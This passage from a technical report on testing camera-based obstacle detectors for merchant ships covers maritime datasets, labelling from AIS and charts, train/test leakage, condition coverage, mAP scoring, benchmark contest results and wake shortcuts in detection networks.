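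Much larger datasets followed. The *Sea Situational Awareness (SeaSAw) Dataset* (2022) has 14.6 million labelled objects from cameras on moving vessels. BSH's *Maritime Collision Avoidance Dataset* (2025) was recorded from several ships in busy northern European waters, so it is unusually close to what a merchant ship's camera records. The table also includes ABOShips, from Finland, and PoLaRIS, which adds object labels to recordings from the Pohang Canal in South Korea. The frame counts for MODS, LaRS and PoLaRIS are from the survey by Liu and colleagues.

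| Dataset | Images or frames | Place and viewpoint | Conditions and sensors | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Maritime Dataset | 17,450 to 31,653, depending on who counts | Singapore; mostly from shore | Visible light, near-infrared | 10, including buoys |
| SeaShips | 31,455, of which 7,000 are public | China; port surveillance cameras | Mainly daylight | 6 inland vessel types |
| MaSTr1325 | 1,325 | Slovenia; small uncrewed boat | Few reflections or sun glitter | Water, sky, obstacles |
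| MODS | 24,090 | Slovenia; small uncrewed boat | Daylight, stereo camera | Vessels, people, other obstacles |
| LaRS | 4,006 | Lakes, rivers and seas | 19 labelled scene attributes | 8 object and 3 background classes |
| ABOShips | 9,880 | Turku, Finland; sightseeing boat | Varied weather and light | Vessel types, seamarks, floating objects |
| PoLaRIS | About 360,000 | Pohang Canal; boat | Colour, thermal, laser scanner, radar | 2 |
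| *SeaSAw* | 1.9 million | Nine sources; moving vessels | Colour | 12 |
| *WUTDet* | 100,576 | Zhoushan, China; one supply vessel | Mostly normal, some fog, little rain or low light | Ships only |
| BSH | Not stated | Baltic to English Channel; several ships | Colour, infrared | 5, based on COLREG |

Bad weather is the most obvious gap in the data. Liu and colleagues found that most public datasets consist of colour images taken in clear weather, and that few record how poor the visibility was. Even in *WUTDet*, which was collected to be varied, only 578 of the 20,115 validation and test images show low light.

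Distant craft are scarce too. A small object in these datasets is usually defined as one covering less than 32 by 32 pixels. Such objects make up 0.16% of those in the public part of SeaShips and 35% of those in *WUTDet*. Yet the six-metre boat is only 32 pixels wide at 312 metres, so nearly everything that matters for the three-mile requirement counts as small. Classes can also be missing altogether. *HMPNet* (2025) introduced Navigation12, a set of images taken from ships. Its twelve classes include lighthouses and wind turbines but not debris or people.

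The recordings are also too short. *SeaClips* has 31,000 frames in 74 videos that last 14 seconds on average. The longest sequence in *MVTD* (2025), a tracking test set, has 4,747 frames, or 2 minutes 38 seconds at 30 frames a second. The ten-minute approach to the six-metre boat would not fit in a recording from either set. *MarPOT* (2026) covers harbours, coastal channels and offshore routes over six months of operations, but its 10,101 frames come from 13 sequences. A tester can calculate recall from any of these sets, but can hardly calculate a miss rate per encounter.

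Public images are still useful for early training. They make a poor final test, since any developer can train on them.

### Labels from AIS, radar and charts

When an annotator can draw a box around a distant ship but can't identify it, AIS can supply the ship's type and distance. The labelling software takes each vessel's last reported position, moves it along the reported course to the time the image was taken, and calculates its bearing from the camera. The bearing gives a column of pixels in which to look for the hull.

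Small errors in position or heading can misplace labels. A vessel crossing at 12 knots normally transmits its position every ten seconds and moves 62 metres between transmissions, which is 55 pixels at one mile. An error of one degree in the ship's own heading shifts every label by 29 pixels. Two vessels on nearly the same bearing can end up with each other's labels, so a person has to check the crowded images.

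Labels taken from AIS can leave out many of the vessels in an image. *Real-time Ship Recognition and Georeferencing for the Improvement of Maritime Situational Awareness* (2024) describes a dataset that the German Aerospace Center made with two fixed cameras at a lock in Bremerhaven. It has 11,625 ship outlines in 3,505 images, but gives an AIS type and position for only one vessel per image, or 30% of the outlines. The limit of one per image was a choice made for that dataset. *BONK-pose* combined images taken on the Elbe in Hamburg with AIS and got 3,829 vessel labels from 3,753 images, about one per image. A set of 1,000 images labelled with ordinary boxes had 1,463 vessels. The two groups of images may differ, so the comparison only hints at how many vessels AIS labelling misses.

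A wooden boat without a transponder gets no label from AIS, so the network learns in training to treat it as water. Using AIS labels for testing also distorts the results. Suppose recordings contain 800 vessels with AIS and 200 without, and the network finds 760 of those with AIS and 80 of those without. Its real recall is 84%. Measured against AIS labels alone, its recall is 95%, and the 80 boats it correctly found without AIS count as false alerts. Retraining the network to remove these "false alerts" would make it worse at detecting boats without AIS, which the camera is there to find.

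Radar tracks fill part of the gap and supply a distance, but they also miss the boats with the weakest echoes. Charts do the same for buoys. Kreis and Kiefer (2025), in *Real-Time Fusion of Visual and Chart Data for Enhanced Maritime Vision*, filmed from rented boats on the east coast of the United States and built a tool in which an annotator clicks a buoy on the chart and links it to its box in the image. They left buoys that were not on the chart unlabelled and treated them as background. That is reasonable for overlaying chart symbols on live video, which was their purpose, but wrong for a collision warning, because a drifting buoy is a hazard whether or not a chart shows it.

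Annotators need to label every visible object in the test set before they look at AIS, radar or charts, and then use those sources to find what they missed. Recording how each label was obtained also helps testers calculate recall separately for vessels with and without a transponder.

Dataset makers disagree about how much detail a label needs. *WUTDet* uses a single class, partly on the ground that vessel type is not a primary concern in avoiding collisions. BSH chose five classes based on COLREG. The rules support BSH's choice, because under Rule 18 a power-driven vessel must normally keep out of the way of a sailing vessel or one engaged in fishing. A sensible scheme labels a distant object "vessel, type unknown" and adds the type once the images show it.

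### How far apart two annotators can be

Small differences between annotators also matter more for distant objects. Suppose two careful annotators each draw a box 6 pixels wide and 3 high around the same boat, one pixel apart both horizontally and vertically. The boxes share 10 of the 26 pixels they cover together, an overlap of 0.38. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the two boxes would not count as a match. For a nearby boat with a box of 60 by 30 pixels, the same one-pixel difference gives an overlap of 0.91.

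Written instructions remove some of the disagreement between annotators. For the single-marina detector in *Frame-to-Panorama Localization and Context-Aware Sampling for Scene-Specific Ship Detection* (2026), annotators left masts and railings out of the bounding boxes. The *WUTDet* annotators boxed only the visible part of a partly hidden ship. Several annotators labelled each *WUTDet* image independently and experts spot-checked the labels, but the dataset's makers published no rate of disagreement. The makers also set the "difficult" flag, which marks doubtful objects, to zero for every ship.

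The way annotators settle disagreements can change a model's score. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which one model's measured errors fell by 30% once three specialists discussed the doubtful cases instead of voting on them. For boats, the best way to settle a disagreement is usually to play the video of the approach backwards. An annotator can then follow a hull that is obvious at half a mile back to the two grey pixels it occupied at three miles. If that fails, testers should exclude the object and report how many they excluded.

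### Keeping near-copies out of the test set

The developer now has to divide the labelled images, usually at random, for example 80% for training, 10% for choosing between versions of the network (the validation set) and 10% for testing. With video, a random split can make test scores misleading. A ten-minute approach sampled at one frame every two seconds gives 300 pictures of the same boat. If each picture has an 80% chance of going to training, 96% of the test pictures have a neighbour in the training set, taken two seconds earlier or later. The network can then score well by memorising how that boat looked that afternoon, a problem called leakage.

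Grimmer and colleagues compared two ways of splitting their river images into training and test data. One split was random. For the other, they used visual features, labels and time stamps to group images of the same scene into 53 clusters, and never divided a cluster between training and test data. They trained two networks on both splits. The smaller network's recall, the share of objects it found, fell from 88.8% with the random split to 50.8% with the grouped one, and its precision fell from 97.0% to 55.1%. The larger network's recall fell from 93.7% to 52.9%.

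Leakage may not account for all of that fall, because the grouped test set also contained different scenes and more than twice as many pieces of natural debris, the hardest class for the networks to detect. Yet the smaller network's detection rate for man-made debris alone also fell, from 97% to 63%, so the change in mixture cannot explain the whole fall. Kayak detection stayed at 100% in both tests. The team also tried only one grouped split, and with 53 clusters the result depends on which ones land in the test set.

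*UniqueShip* (2026) repeated the comparison on underwater sound recordings of ships, using five splits per method. Removing leakage cut the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 13 to 14 points on one dataset and by 61 on another. To prevent leakage, the researchers kept all recordings of a vessel in the same subset, identifying each vessel by its MMSI, the identity number that its AIS transmits. The numbers do not carry over to cameras, but camera datasets can be split wrongly in the same way.

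Splitting by voyage is the minimum for a ship. Which larger unit to use depends on what the owner wants to conclude from the test:

- A system that stays on one ship and one route can be tested on later voyages of that ship.
- A system for a whole fleet needs test images from ships that supplied no training images, because camera height and lens differ.
- A system sold for new waters needs a region that is absent from training.

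All images of a ferry that passes the camera every day must also be on one side of the split, or the network can score well on the test by recognizing that ferry. *SeaDronesSee* (2021), a drone dataset for finding people in the water, divides each video into three consecutive parts for training, validation and testing. This mostly avoids putting neighbouring frames in different parts, but the same swimmers and light can appear in all three. The marina researchers kept all frames of each recording sequence together, in 182 groups, which suits a detector meant for that one marina.

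Older collections often lack the information needed to separate training and test images cleanly. *SEALECT* (2026), a project on retrieving vessel images, had no consistent sequence labels in its source datasets, so it used another network to measure how similar the images were. It kept each group of near-duplicates on one side of the split and deleted 630 training images that still resembled a test image too closely. Experiments in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found that models memorise nearly identical images as well as exact copies.

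An assessor can check a split between training and test data for leakage by deliberately adding more and measuring how much the model's scores improve. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) tested this by moving road images from one side of the split to the other in steps. On a clean split, mAP and the F1 score rose by more than 12% at each of the first two steps. On a split that was already leaking, further leakage never raised either score by more than 5%. If deliberate leakage hardly improves a vendor's score, the vendor's original split was probably leaking. These thresholds come from one road dataset, so the assessor would have to establish new ones for ship video.

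Whoever runs the final test should hold a further, sealed test set that the developer has never seen. Hawkins and colleagues want the people who collect it to look for realistic ways to make the network fail. They also want its contents hidden from the developers, who could otherwise train the network to avoid those particular failures without fixing the general weakness.

### A coverage table with 864 cells

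To see what the recordings cover, the tester tags each image with its conditions and counts. Take four visibility bands, three light conditions, four sea states, six target types and three distance bands. They combine into 4 × 3 × 4 × 6 × 3 = 864 cells. Spread evenly, 50,000 images with one object each would put about 58 in every cell. Ships do not meet the world evenly, and a plausible set of recordings might look like this:

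| Condition | Assumed share of images |
|---|---|
| Visibility | Over 5 nm 80%; 2–5 nm 14%; 0.5–2 nm 5%; under 0.5 nm 1% |
| Light | Day 75%; night 15%; twilight 10% |
| Sea state | 0–2 35%; 3 45%; 4 17%; 5 or higher 3% |
| Target | Merchant ship 60%; fishing boat 15%; pleasure craft 12%; buoy 10%; debris 2%; person 1% |
| Distance | Under 1 nm 45%; 1–3 nm 35%; over 3 nm 20% |

Multiplying the shares gives a rough number of images for each cell. Merchant ships less than a mile away by day, in the best visibility and sea state 3, get 3,645. Pleasure craft one to three miles away at twilight, in visibility of 0.5 to 2 miles and sea state 4, get fewer than two.

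An ordinary camera cannot record a boat more than three miles away when visibility is under two miles, and such combinations account for 216 cells that can never be filled. Of the remaining 648 cells, about 134 have an expected count below one image, and only 126 reach the average of 58. Real recordings will differ because the conditions are not independent. For example, thick fog seldom occurs with strong wind, and pleasure craft stay in harbour when the sea is rough.

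The image count overstates how well the dataset covers the conditions. At 300 images per ten-minute encounter, the 50,000 images come from only about 167 encounters. Each approach passes through all the distance bands, so distance can be left out, leaving 288 combinations of the other four conditions. Even if every encounter had a different combination, at least 121 combinations would have no encounters.

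For each empty cell, the tester first has to find out from weather records and fishing harbours whether the combination occurs on the route, and note the answer in the table next to the zero. If it does occur, someone has to collect recordings of it, or the owner has to exclude it from the ODD.

Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) often sacrifices little operating time. Excluding visibility under half a mile and sea state 5 or higher removes about 4% of operating time, if the shares of images match the shares of time, and the officer has to cover that 4%. The exclusion cuts the fillable cells from 648 to 432, and those with less than one expected image from 134 to 35. All 35 involve debris or a person in the water. Adjusting the weather limits won't remove those cells, because people fall overboard in all weather, but a crew can stage them with dummies and floating objects.

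Targeted recording can work with a small number of images. *Temporal Context for Robust Maritime Obstacle Detection* (2022) added 153 images of strong reflections and sun glitter to MaSTr1325, which had few such examples. The images came from online videos and the team's own recordings. Training sampled the old and new sets with equal probability, so the 153 new images carried as much weight as the original 1,325.

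Hawkins and colleagues concede that most practical systems cannot collect data for every combination of conditions. Their example, road signs in varied weather, light and degrees of concealment, has 16,856 combinations. They ask for an explanation of why each gap does not matter. A tester short of time can instead check that the data cover every pair of conditions, such as night with debris or fog with fishing boats. The ship example has 157 such pairs. This check finds the obvious gaps but can miss a failure that needs three conditions together, such as a low sun on calm water behind a small white hull.

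The count has to cover the training and test images separately. If only the training set has pictures of debris at night, the network may have learned to find it, but the test results can't show whether it has.

### Near-collisions and synthetic images

Near-collisions are missing from most logs because crews usually prevent them. If an officer sees a six-metre boat and turns to pass 0.9 miles clear, the boat is never more than six pixels wide in the recording. The rare close calls happen when the officer is distracted, or when haze or glare makes it hard for both the officer and the camera to see. A year of uneventful voyages therefore provides little data on the encounters in which the network would be needed most.

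Simulators can produce any number of such encounters, with perfect labels and no danger to anyone, but experiments are needed to find out whether training on the images improves a network. *SimuShips* (2022) presents 9,471 simulated images of ships in varied weather and light. A detector trained on real and simulated images together had 2.9% higher recall over all classes than one trained without the simulated images. This modest gain concerns only the use of simulated images for training. The simulated set is also of limited use here because, like the real ones, it contains mostly large objects (68%) and few small ones (13%).

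Another method alters real pictures. Liu and colleagues describe the standard formula for haze, in which each point in the new picture is

*g* = *f t* + *A* (1 − *t*)

where *f* is the brightness in the clear picture, *A* the brightness of the haze, and *t* the share of the light that gets through. That share falls with distance. If visibility is defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, a boat at a quarter of that distance keeps 47% of its contrast, and one at half of it keeps 22%. A developer who applies the same *t* to the whole picture makes near and far boats equally faint, and the network learns a fog that does not exist. Getting it right takes a distance for every object, which AIS, radar or a GPS logger can supply.

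Newer methods train a generative network to turn clear scenes into rainy or foggy ones. Liu and colleagues reviewed these methods in 2026 and found that most studies concern road traffic. They regarded the studies as a guide for maritime work because the atmosphere degrades images in similar ways. That is true of the air between camera and object, but spray on the lens, breaking waves and the glitter path under a low sun have no close equivalent on a road.

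Images of empty water are easy for a ship to collect, and adding them to the training set can improve detection. When Grimmer and colleagues (2025) added images of empty river to their grouped training set until these made up 20% of it, the smaller network's recall rose from 50.8% to 58.2% and its precision from 55.1% to 70.4%. Adding more lowered recall again. The test set also changed slightly because it received empty images too, but those can only add false alerts, so they cannot explain the higher precision.

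Synthetic images are suitable for training, provided that real images decide the test result. They can also supplement the test set if they are scored separately. Before relying on that score, the tester should check that the network misses about the same share of objects in real and synthetic images of the same condition, such as moderate haze. Altered copies of a real image must stay in the same set as the original, or information will leak between the training and test sets.

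### Documenting the data

A dataset without records loses most of its value as evidence, because nobody can later reconstruct what was left out. Hawkins and colleagues ask for a log of the decisions made while collecting, processing and augmenting the data. For ship video, it needs at least the following:

- for each voyage, the ship, route and dates, and the camera's model, lens, height and calibration
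- the rule for keeping frames, and how many were discarded for blur, similarity or lack of ships
- the origin of each label, the annotators' instructions and how often they disagreed
- the voyages, vessels and regions on each side of the split
- the coverage table in images and encounters, with a reason beside each empty cell
- the licence, the simulator settings for any synthetic images, and the dataset's version

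The entry for known biases is the most worth reading. Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) include a filled-in example for a collection of 50,000 images, which notes that most were taken in daylight and that this might affect accuracy at night. An assessor can act on that note by asking for the night-time recall or by removing night from the ODD.

The log should also record who has had access to the sealed test set and how often they have used it. A developer who submits ten versions of a network and learns each score can choose the version that happens to suit those encounters, even without seeing the images. After enough attempts, the tester needs new recordings.

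## What benchmark scores say about reliability at sea

Developers usually report their network's score on a public benchmark, a fixed set of labelled images with a fixed scoring rule, so that buyers can compare networks. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP). An assessor who reads "mAP 72%" in a brochure needs to know how that score is calculated before deciding what it implies about detecting a six-metre boat three miles ahead.

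### Mean average precision on five boats

Suppose the test images contain five boats, and the detector draws seven rectangles. A rectangle counts as correct here if its overlap with the labelled one is 0.5 or more. The tester goes through the rectangles from most to least confident, and after each one calculates recall and precision for all the rectangles so far.

| Confidence | What the rectangle contains | Recall so far | Precision so far |
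|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Boat | 20% | 100% |
| 0.90 | Boat | 40% | 100% |
| 0.80 | Wave | 40% | 67% |
| 0.70 | Boat | 60% | 75% |
| 0.50 | Wave | 60% | 60% |
| 0.30 | Boat | 80% | 67% |
| 0.20 | Wave | 80% | 57% |

Average precision is precision averaged over all recall levels from 0 to 100%. At each level, the tester takes the best precision that the detector reaches at that recall or a higher one. That gives 100% for the first 40 points of recall, 75% for the next 20, 67% for the 20 after that, and zero for the last 20, because the detector never finds the fifth boat:

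0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.68

The "mean" in mAP is an average over classes. If the same detector scores 0.40 on buoys, its mAP is 0.54.

Most recent benchmarks also repeat the calculation at ten overlap thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95, and average the results. Suppose the rectangle with confidence 0.70 overlaps its boat by only 0.6. At thresholds of 0.65 and above, that rectangle counts as a false report and its boat as missed, so average precision falls to 0.50. If the other correct rectangles fit perfectly, the ten-threshold average is 0.555, which is lower than the score at the 0.50 threshold alone even though the detector found the same boats.

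Like recall and precision, average precision ignores distance and time. It is also the same whether the missed fifth boat lay dead ahead or was moored astern. And it covers every confidence threshold, while a detector on a ship runs at one. At a threshold of 0.6, this detector finds three boats and mistakes one wave for a boat. At 0.25, it finds four boats and mistakes two waves for boats. An officer would notice the difference, but the average precision is 0.68 in both cases.

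### The newest scores

The most useful recent results come from the Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi), which runs contests on test images whose labels the organisers keep hidden. *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin et al., 2026) describes five contests that closed in March 2026, and *3rd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2025* (Kiefer, Žust et al., 2025) describes the previous round. The table shows the winners of the 2026 contests and of two 2025 contests that the organisers did not repeat.

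| Contest | Winner | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal detection, 2026 | Ensemble of six networks | Average precision 48.7% over ten thresholds, 82.7% at overlap 0.5 | 381 images from German, British and Dutch waters; 2 to 3 minutes per image |
| Matching buoys to the chart, 2026 | Skyline-aware association | Precision 92.5%, recall 69.3% | 924 colour images |
| Outlining each obstacle (LaRS), 2026 | M2F-DINOv3 | Panoptic quality 53.5%; 37.7% for movable obstacles | 1,203 images |
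| Obstacles on a small onboard computer (LaRS), 2026 | DSOS-Net | Precision 62.6%, recall 69.7% | Images of 768 × 384 pixels; 66.5 per second |
| Colour, thermal and laser scanner, 2026 | GatedMemorySAM | Overlap on movable obstacles 78.8% by day, 35.4% by night | Hidden test images taken at night |
| Obstacles, no speed limit (LaRS), 2025 | WaterFormer | Precision 81.6%, recall 88.0% | 1.7 images per second on a powerful desktop graphics card |
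| Buoys with distance, 2025 | Data Enhance | Average precision 74.2% at overlap 0.5; distance wrong by about 15% | 2,268 images |

Panoptic quality multiplies a score for how well the outlines of detected obstacles fit the labels by a detection score. The detection score is the number of hits divided by the sum of the hits, half the misses and half the false alarms.

In the two contests that use the LaRS obstacle benchmark, recall falls from 88% to about 70% when the network has to run at 30 or more images a second on a small device. A vendor might quote the large network's score but install the small one. The ensemble that won the thermal contest is a more extreme case, because a ship at 18 knots covers 0.6 to 0.9 nautical miles while the ensemble processes one image. The organisers' baseline processes about 32 images a second and scores 31.4%.

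Training on the test images helped the thermal winner as well. The team had its networks predict labels for the 381 unlabelled test images and then trained on those predictions. This is a recognised way to use scarce data in a contest, but in an approval test it would mean testing the network on images it had already trained on. The third-place team gained 2.7 points by correcting inconsistent labels for wind turbines in the training data, which is more than the 1.8 points that separated it from the winner.

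Rankings also depend on what the organisers choose to reward. In the buoy contest, the runner-up found 76.0% of the buoys and the winner 69.3%, but the winner ranked first because half the score measures how tightly the rectangles fit the buoys. An officer who wants to know that a buoy is there would prefer the runner-up. In the small-computer contest, the entry with the best recall (75.8%) came fifth because its precision was 32.1%, or about two false reports for every correct one.

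The LaRS benchmark multiplies the F1 score by a pixel-by-pixel measure of overlap because either can mislead on its own. A network that labels the entire picture as one obstacle would be credited with detecting every boat, with only one false detection per image, and so get a very high F1 score. Missing a buoy barely lowers the overlap score, because a buoy covers so few pixels.

Scores have improved considerably since 2018, when *Are object detection assessment criteria ready for maritime computer vision?* reported 28% precision and 41% recall for a neural network at an overlap of 0.5. None of the six older methods in the same comparison exceeded 15% precision or 14% recall. The later MODS benchmark, recorded from a small uncrewed boat, scores all obstacles and then separately scores those within a "danger zone" of 15 metres, according to *eWaSR* (2023). That distance suits a small boat,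 but a container ship at 18 knots covers it in 1.6 seconds.

On LaRS, the best F1 score in the contest without a speed limit rose from 80.2% in the 2024 round to 84.7% in the 2025 round. In the two contests that ran again in 2026, the winning panoptic quality fell from 53.9% in 2025 to 53.5%, and the winning combined score on the small computer fell from 64.2% to 61.9%. The organisers' own entry, PanSR, still leads the panoptic table with 57.3%.

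### Small ships account for most of the difference

Benchmarks don't report scores by distance, but many report them by size in the image, which is the nearest substitute. *WUTDet* compares 20 detectors trained on its images from Zhoushan. The best, DEIM-D-FINE-S, scored 71.8% overall across ten thresholds, and YOLOv8-S, a common detector of similar size, scored 62.5%. They scored almost the same on large ships, at 88.4% and 87.2%, but on objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels they scored 56.7% and 33.5%. A buyer who compared only the overall scores, which differ by nine points, would miss the 23-point gap on distant boats.

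Even "small" is a coarse category, since the labelled ships in *WUTDet* go down to 12 pixels in area. The ten YOLO-type and related detectors also received every picture shrunk to 640 by 640 pixels. This cuts a picture 1,920 pixels wide to a third of its width, so the six-metre boat that spanned ten pixels at one kilometre spans only about three. For one detector, VMamba-T, enlarging the input from that size to 1,333 by 800 raised the score on small ships from 3.7% to 34.5% but cut the speed from 7.9 to 3.0 images a second. The camera arithmetic used to set the requirement therefore holds only if the network receives the picture at full resolution, which an assessor has to check.

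The thermal contest had the same difficulty. About 63% of its labelled objects were smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, and the median buoy or other navigational object measured 8 by 19. The teams found that enlarging the input helped more than any other change. In LaRS, too, detection rates were lowest for the smallest obstacles, which were also the most numerous.

### Tested on somebody else's images

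All the scores so far come from test images that resemble the training images. Domain shift is a difference between the two, and the simplest way to measure its effect is to train on one dataset and test on another.

The *WUTDet* team did this with a mixed set of 3,276 images, called Ship-GEN. It contains part of their own test set, part of the test set of WaterScenes, and the whole test set of WSODD, the last two being earlier collections of water-surface images. Here is what happened to their best detector, trained on *WUTDet*:

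| Ships | Average precision on *WUTDet* | Average precision on the mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| All | 71.8% | 46.3% |
| Small | 56.7% | 44.6% |
| Medium | 73.1% | 45.4% |
| Large | 88.4% | 49.6% |

Scores fell most for large ships, which had looked like a solved problem. Some of the drop may come from the labels, because annotators draw bounding boxes differently from one dataset to another, and these differences lower scores at the stricter overlap thresholds. But average recall over the same thresholds also fell, from 77.1% to 61.2%.

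The real drop in unfamiliar waters is probably larger, since the mixed set includes some of *WUTDet*'s own data. Leakage may also have inflated the 71.8%, since *WUTDet* does not mention keeping all images from a voyage in the same split.

The team also trained the same detector on the other two collections. On the mixed set it then scored 31.9% (WSODD) and 25.4% (WaterScenes), which the team takes as evidence that *WUTDet* teaches more general features. That seems right for small ships, where the detector scored 44.6% after training on *WUTDet*, against 5.4% (WSODD) and 10.0% (WaterScenes). On large ships, however, all eight detectors in the comparison did better after training on WSODD than on *WUTDet*, most likely because the mixed set includes WSODD's entire test set. Since a "cross-dataset" score can include test images from the same collection as the training images, an assessor should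 ask for a result on a collection that contributed nothing to the training.

The type of training label also matters. *Learning with Weak Annotations for Robust Maritime Obstacle Detection* (2022) tested a network trained on images from a small boat (MaSTr1325) on the Singapore Maritime Dataset, which was filmed mostly from shore. The network scored 5.1 percentage points higher when trained with coarse labels than with detailed, pixel-by-pixel ones. Relabeling existing images may therefore recover some of the performance a network loses in new waters.

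### Why fog can improve a score

The *WUTDet* team also scored its detectors separately by weather and light. These are the results for three of them:

| Detector | Normal | Fog | Low light | Glare | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEIM-D-FINE-S | 71.9% | 72.9% | 72.9% | 70.7% | 65.5% |
| YOLOX-S | 67.3% | 69.9% | 69.8% | 66.6% | 60.5% |
| YOLOv8-S | 61.7% | 67.1% | 69.9% | 63.9% | 56.7% |

Rain lowers the scores of these three detectors by five to seven points, which is plausible, but fog and low light raise them. All 20 detectors scored higher in fog than in normal conditions, although the accompanying text describes a decline.

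The likely reason is that annotators can only label what they can see. Suppose 100 boats are within three miles. On a clear day an annotator labels all 100 and the detector finds 80, so recall is 80%. In fog, only the nearest 60 are visible, so the annotator labels those, and the detector finds 54. The reported recall is 90%, but the detector found only 54% of the boats actually there. *WUTDet* has 2.9 labelled ships per image in fog and 4.0 in normal conditions, which fits this explanation, though the foggy images might come from emptier water. Either way, a score in fog is weak evidence of reliability unless radar, AIS or a GPS logger establishes how many boats were present.

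A simulator avoids the problem because the position of every ship is known. Feng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Image Restoration and Navigational Safety in Hazy Conditions*, built 12,312 simulated harbour and sea images in which each hazy image has a clear version and a known visibility. They measured how detection accuracy changes with visibility, then used that relation to convert a detector's accuracy on dehazed images into metres of regained visibility, which the usual measures of image quality don't provide.

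They also suggest that a gain from under 1,000 metres to over 2,000 could let authorities lift restrictions on traffic. That seems premature. Software can amplify the contrast that remains in a hazy picture, but a small boat beyond the limit of visibility has almost none. An average over simulated ships could rise substantially while that boat stays invisible. I would first want to see the conversion hold for real boats at logged distances.

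Measured performance drops most at night. In the MaCVi contest that combined colour, thermal and laser-scanner data, the winner's overlap between predicted and labelled movable obstacles fell from 78.8% by day to 35.4% by night. The runner-up fell from 70.3% to 7.4%, and the third team from 60.7% to 13.5%. These drops occurred even though the systems had a thermal camera, which hardly depends on daylight.

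Almost no benchmark results are broken down by sea state. *WUTDet* does not report results by wave height, and the LaRS contests group theirs by type of water, light, reflections and conditions such as rain or debris. Anyone validating a system up to sea state 4 will have to measure how sea state affects it themselves.

### Does the detector see the hull or the wake?

A moving boat trails a wake that is often longer and brighter than the boat itself. Nothing in training specifies that only the hull matters, so a network may learn to identify vessels by the white streak. Machine-learning researchers call this a shortcut, a cue that works on the training images for the wrong reason. The boat most at risk of being missed is a stopped one, like the six-metre boat in the detection requirement, because it has no wake.

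Wang, Wang and colleagues set out to measure this in *Hull First, Wake Second* (August 2026). They took more than 3,000 images from each of three public sources, about 10,000 in all: a collection of aerial ship photographs, the Singapore Maritime Dataset, and the drone dataset SeaDronesSee. They labeled every vessel as having a clear wake, a weak wake or no wake, or as ambiguous. They also outlined hulls, wakes, patches of water that only look like wakes, and other clutter.

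These labels allowed three tests that ordinary average precision leaves out. The first scored vessels with little or no wake separately. The second counted false detections on wake-like water. The third weakened the wake in the network's internal representation of the image by up to half and measured how far the network's confidence in each real vessel fell, which should be very little if the network recognises hulls.

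| Detector | Average precision, all vessels | Average precision, weak or no wake | False reports on wake-like water | Average fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 54.6% | 43.2% | 118 | 0.226 |
| YOLO11-m | 57.3% | 45.5% | 109 | 0.207 |
| Mask2Former | 58.9% | 48.6% | 90 | 0.178 |
| HullWake (the authors' own) | 61.8% | 54.6% | 62 | 0.128 |

Every existing detector lost ten points or more on vessels without a clear wake. A boat that Faster R-CNN detects with a confidence of 0.65 would drop to about 0.42 without its wake, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would remove it from the bridge display.

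HullWake is Faster R-CNN with a separate channel for the wake. The network locates the vessel from the hull alone, then looks for a wake in a strip off each end of the hull, because bow and stern can be hard to tell apart. It can use the wake only to adjust its confidence. The channel learned what real wakes look like from the outlined examples. Training also penalised the network when weakening the wake changed its answer, when the wake alone produced high confidence, and when the hull and wake channels carried the same information.

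The improvement depended on the restraints. Adding the wake channel without them lowered average precision on vessels with little or no wake from 43.2% to 41.9% and raised false reports from 118 to 137. Training the channel to recognize wakes brought the largest single gain, to 50.6% and 76 false reports. The figures in the table come from using all the measures together. The gain over plain Faster R-CNN on these vessels was between 8.7 and 10.5 points in each of the three sources, so it does not come from one kind of image.

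There are two reasons for caution. About two-thirds of the images were taken from the air, where the whole wake is visible, whereas from a ship's bridge a wake is foreshortened and often hidden behind the hull. The fall-in-confidence test also relies on a map of the wake that HullWake produces, and the paper does not explain how the test was applied to detectors that have no such map. The scores on vessels without wakes and the false reports are firmer evidence. Even the improved detector scores seven points lower on vessels without wakes than on vessels overall.

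A ship project can run a simpler version of the test. The crew films the same boat under way and then stopped, at the same distances and in the same light, and the tester compares the distances at which the network first detects it.

Wakes are probably not the only shortcut. Some shortcuts are deliberate, which makes them easier to find. *Aerial Maritime Vessel Detection and Identification* (Barisic Kulas, Petric and Bogdan, 2025) describes a drone that had to pick out one known boat among several. Its software deletes blue and white pixels to remove the sea from each picture, then rejects a candidate boat if too little is left. The researchers switch this rule off when the wanted boat is blue or white. Nobody can read or switch off a rule like that in a trained network. The thermal team that corrected the wind turbines also suppressed any buoy detected above the estimated skyline, which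 gained 1.2 points. That rule could delete a real buoy if haze or the ship's motion puts the estimated skyline too low.

### One boat in twenty

Shortcuts matter because they make a detector miss the same boats repeatedly. Suppose two detectors are each tested on 1,000 boats, with 300 frames per boat, and each has a recall of 90% over all frames.

Detector A never detects 5% of the boats and detects the others in 94.7% of frames, so its recall is 0.95 × 0.947, or 90%. Detector B also has 90% recall, but it detects every boat in 90% of frames and its misses are random. In a test with 1,000 boats and 300,000 frames, each detector misses about 30,000 frames. Half of A's misses come from 50 boats that never appeared on the display, while B has a one in ten billion chance of missing a given boat in ten consecutive frames.

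If their confidence scores are also similar, the two detectors get the same average precision. At sea, however, B is a good detector, while A misses one boat in twenty. A's miss rate is 200 times the one in 4,000 that was acceptable in the earlier example with an alert officer on the bridge.

The problem may be even worse for a ship on a fixed route. If A can't detect a particular grey fishing boat from the next harbour, the ship will meet that boat every week and A will miss it every time. The 5% was a share of boats, and the share of encounters depends on which boats are out fishing.

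A tester can tell A and B apart by calculating the share of frames in which the detector found each boat, then plotting the results. B finds nearly every boat in 85% to 95% of frames, while A finds most boats in about 95% of frames and a small group in none. This test requires labels that identify the same boat from frame to frame. *WUTDet*, like most detection benchmarks, only has rectangles that aren't linked between frames, but it lists tracking labels as planned work.

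### How much tracking, radar and bigger models recover

Judging a perception system by its detector alone would be unfair, since a ship also has a tracker, radar and perhaps a larger network than the benchmark's baseline. Each of these improves on the baseline detector's performance, but it is unclear how much of that improvement anyone has measured.

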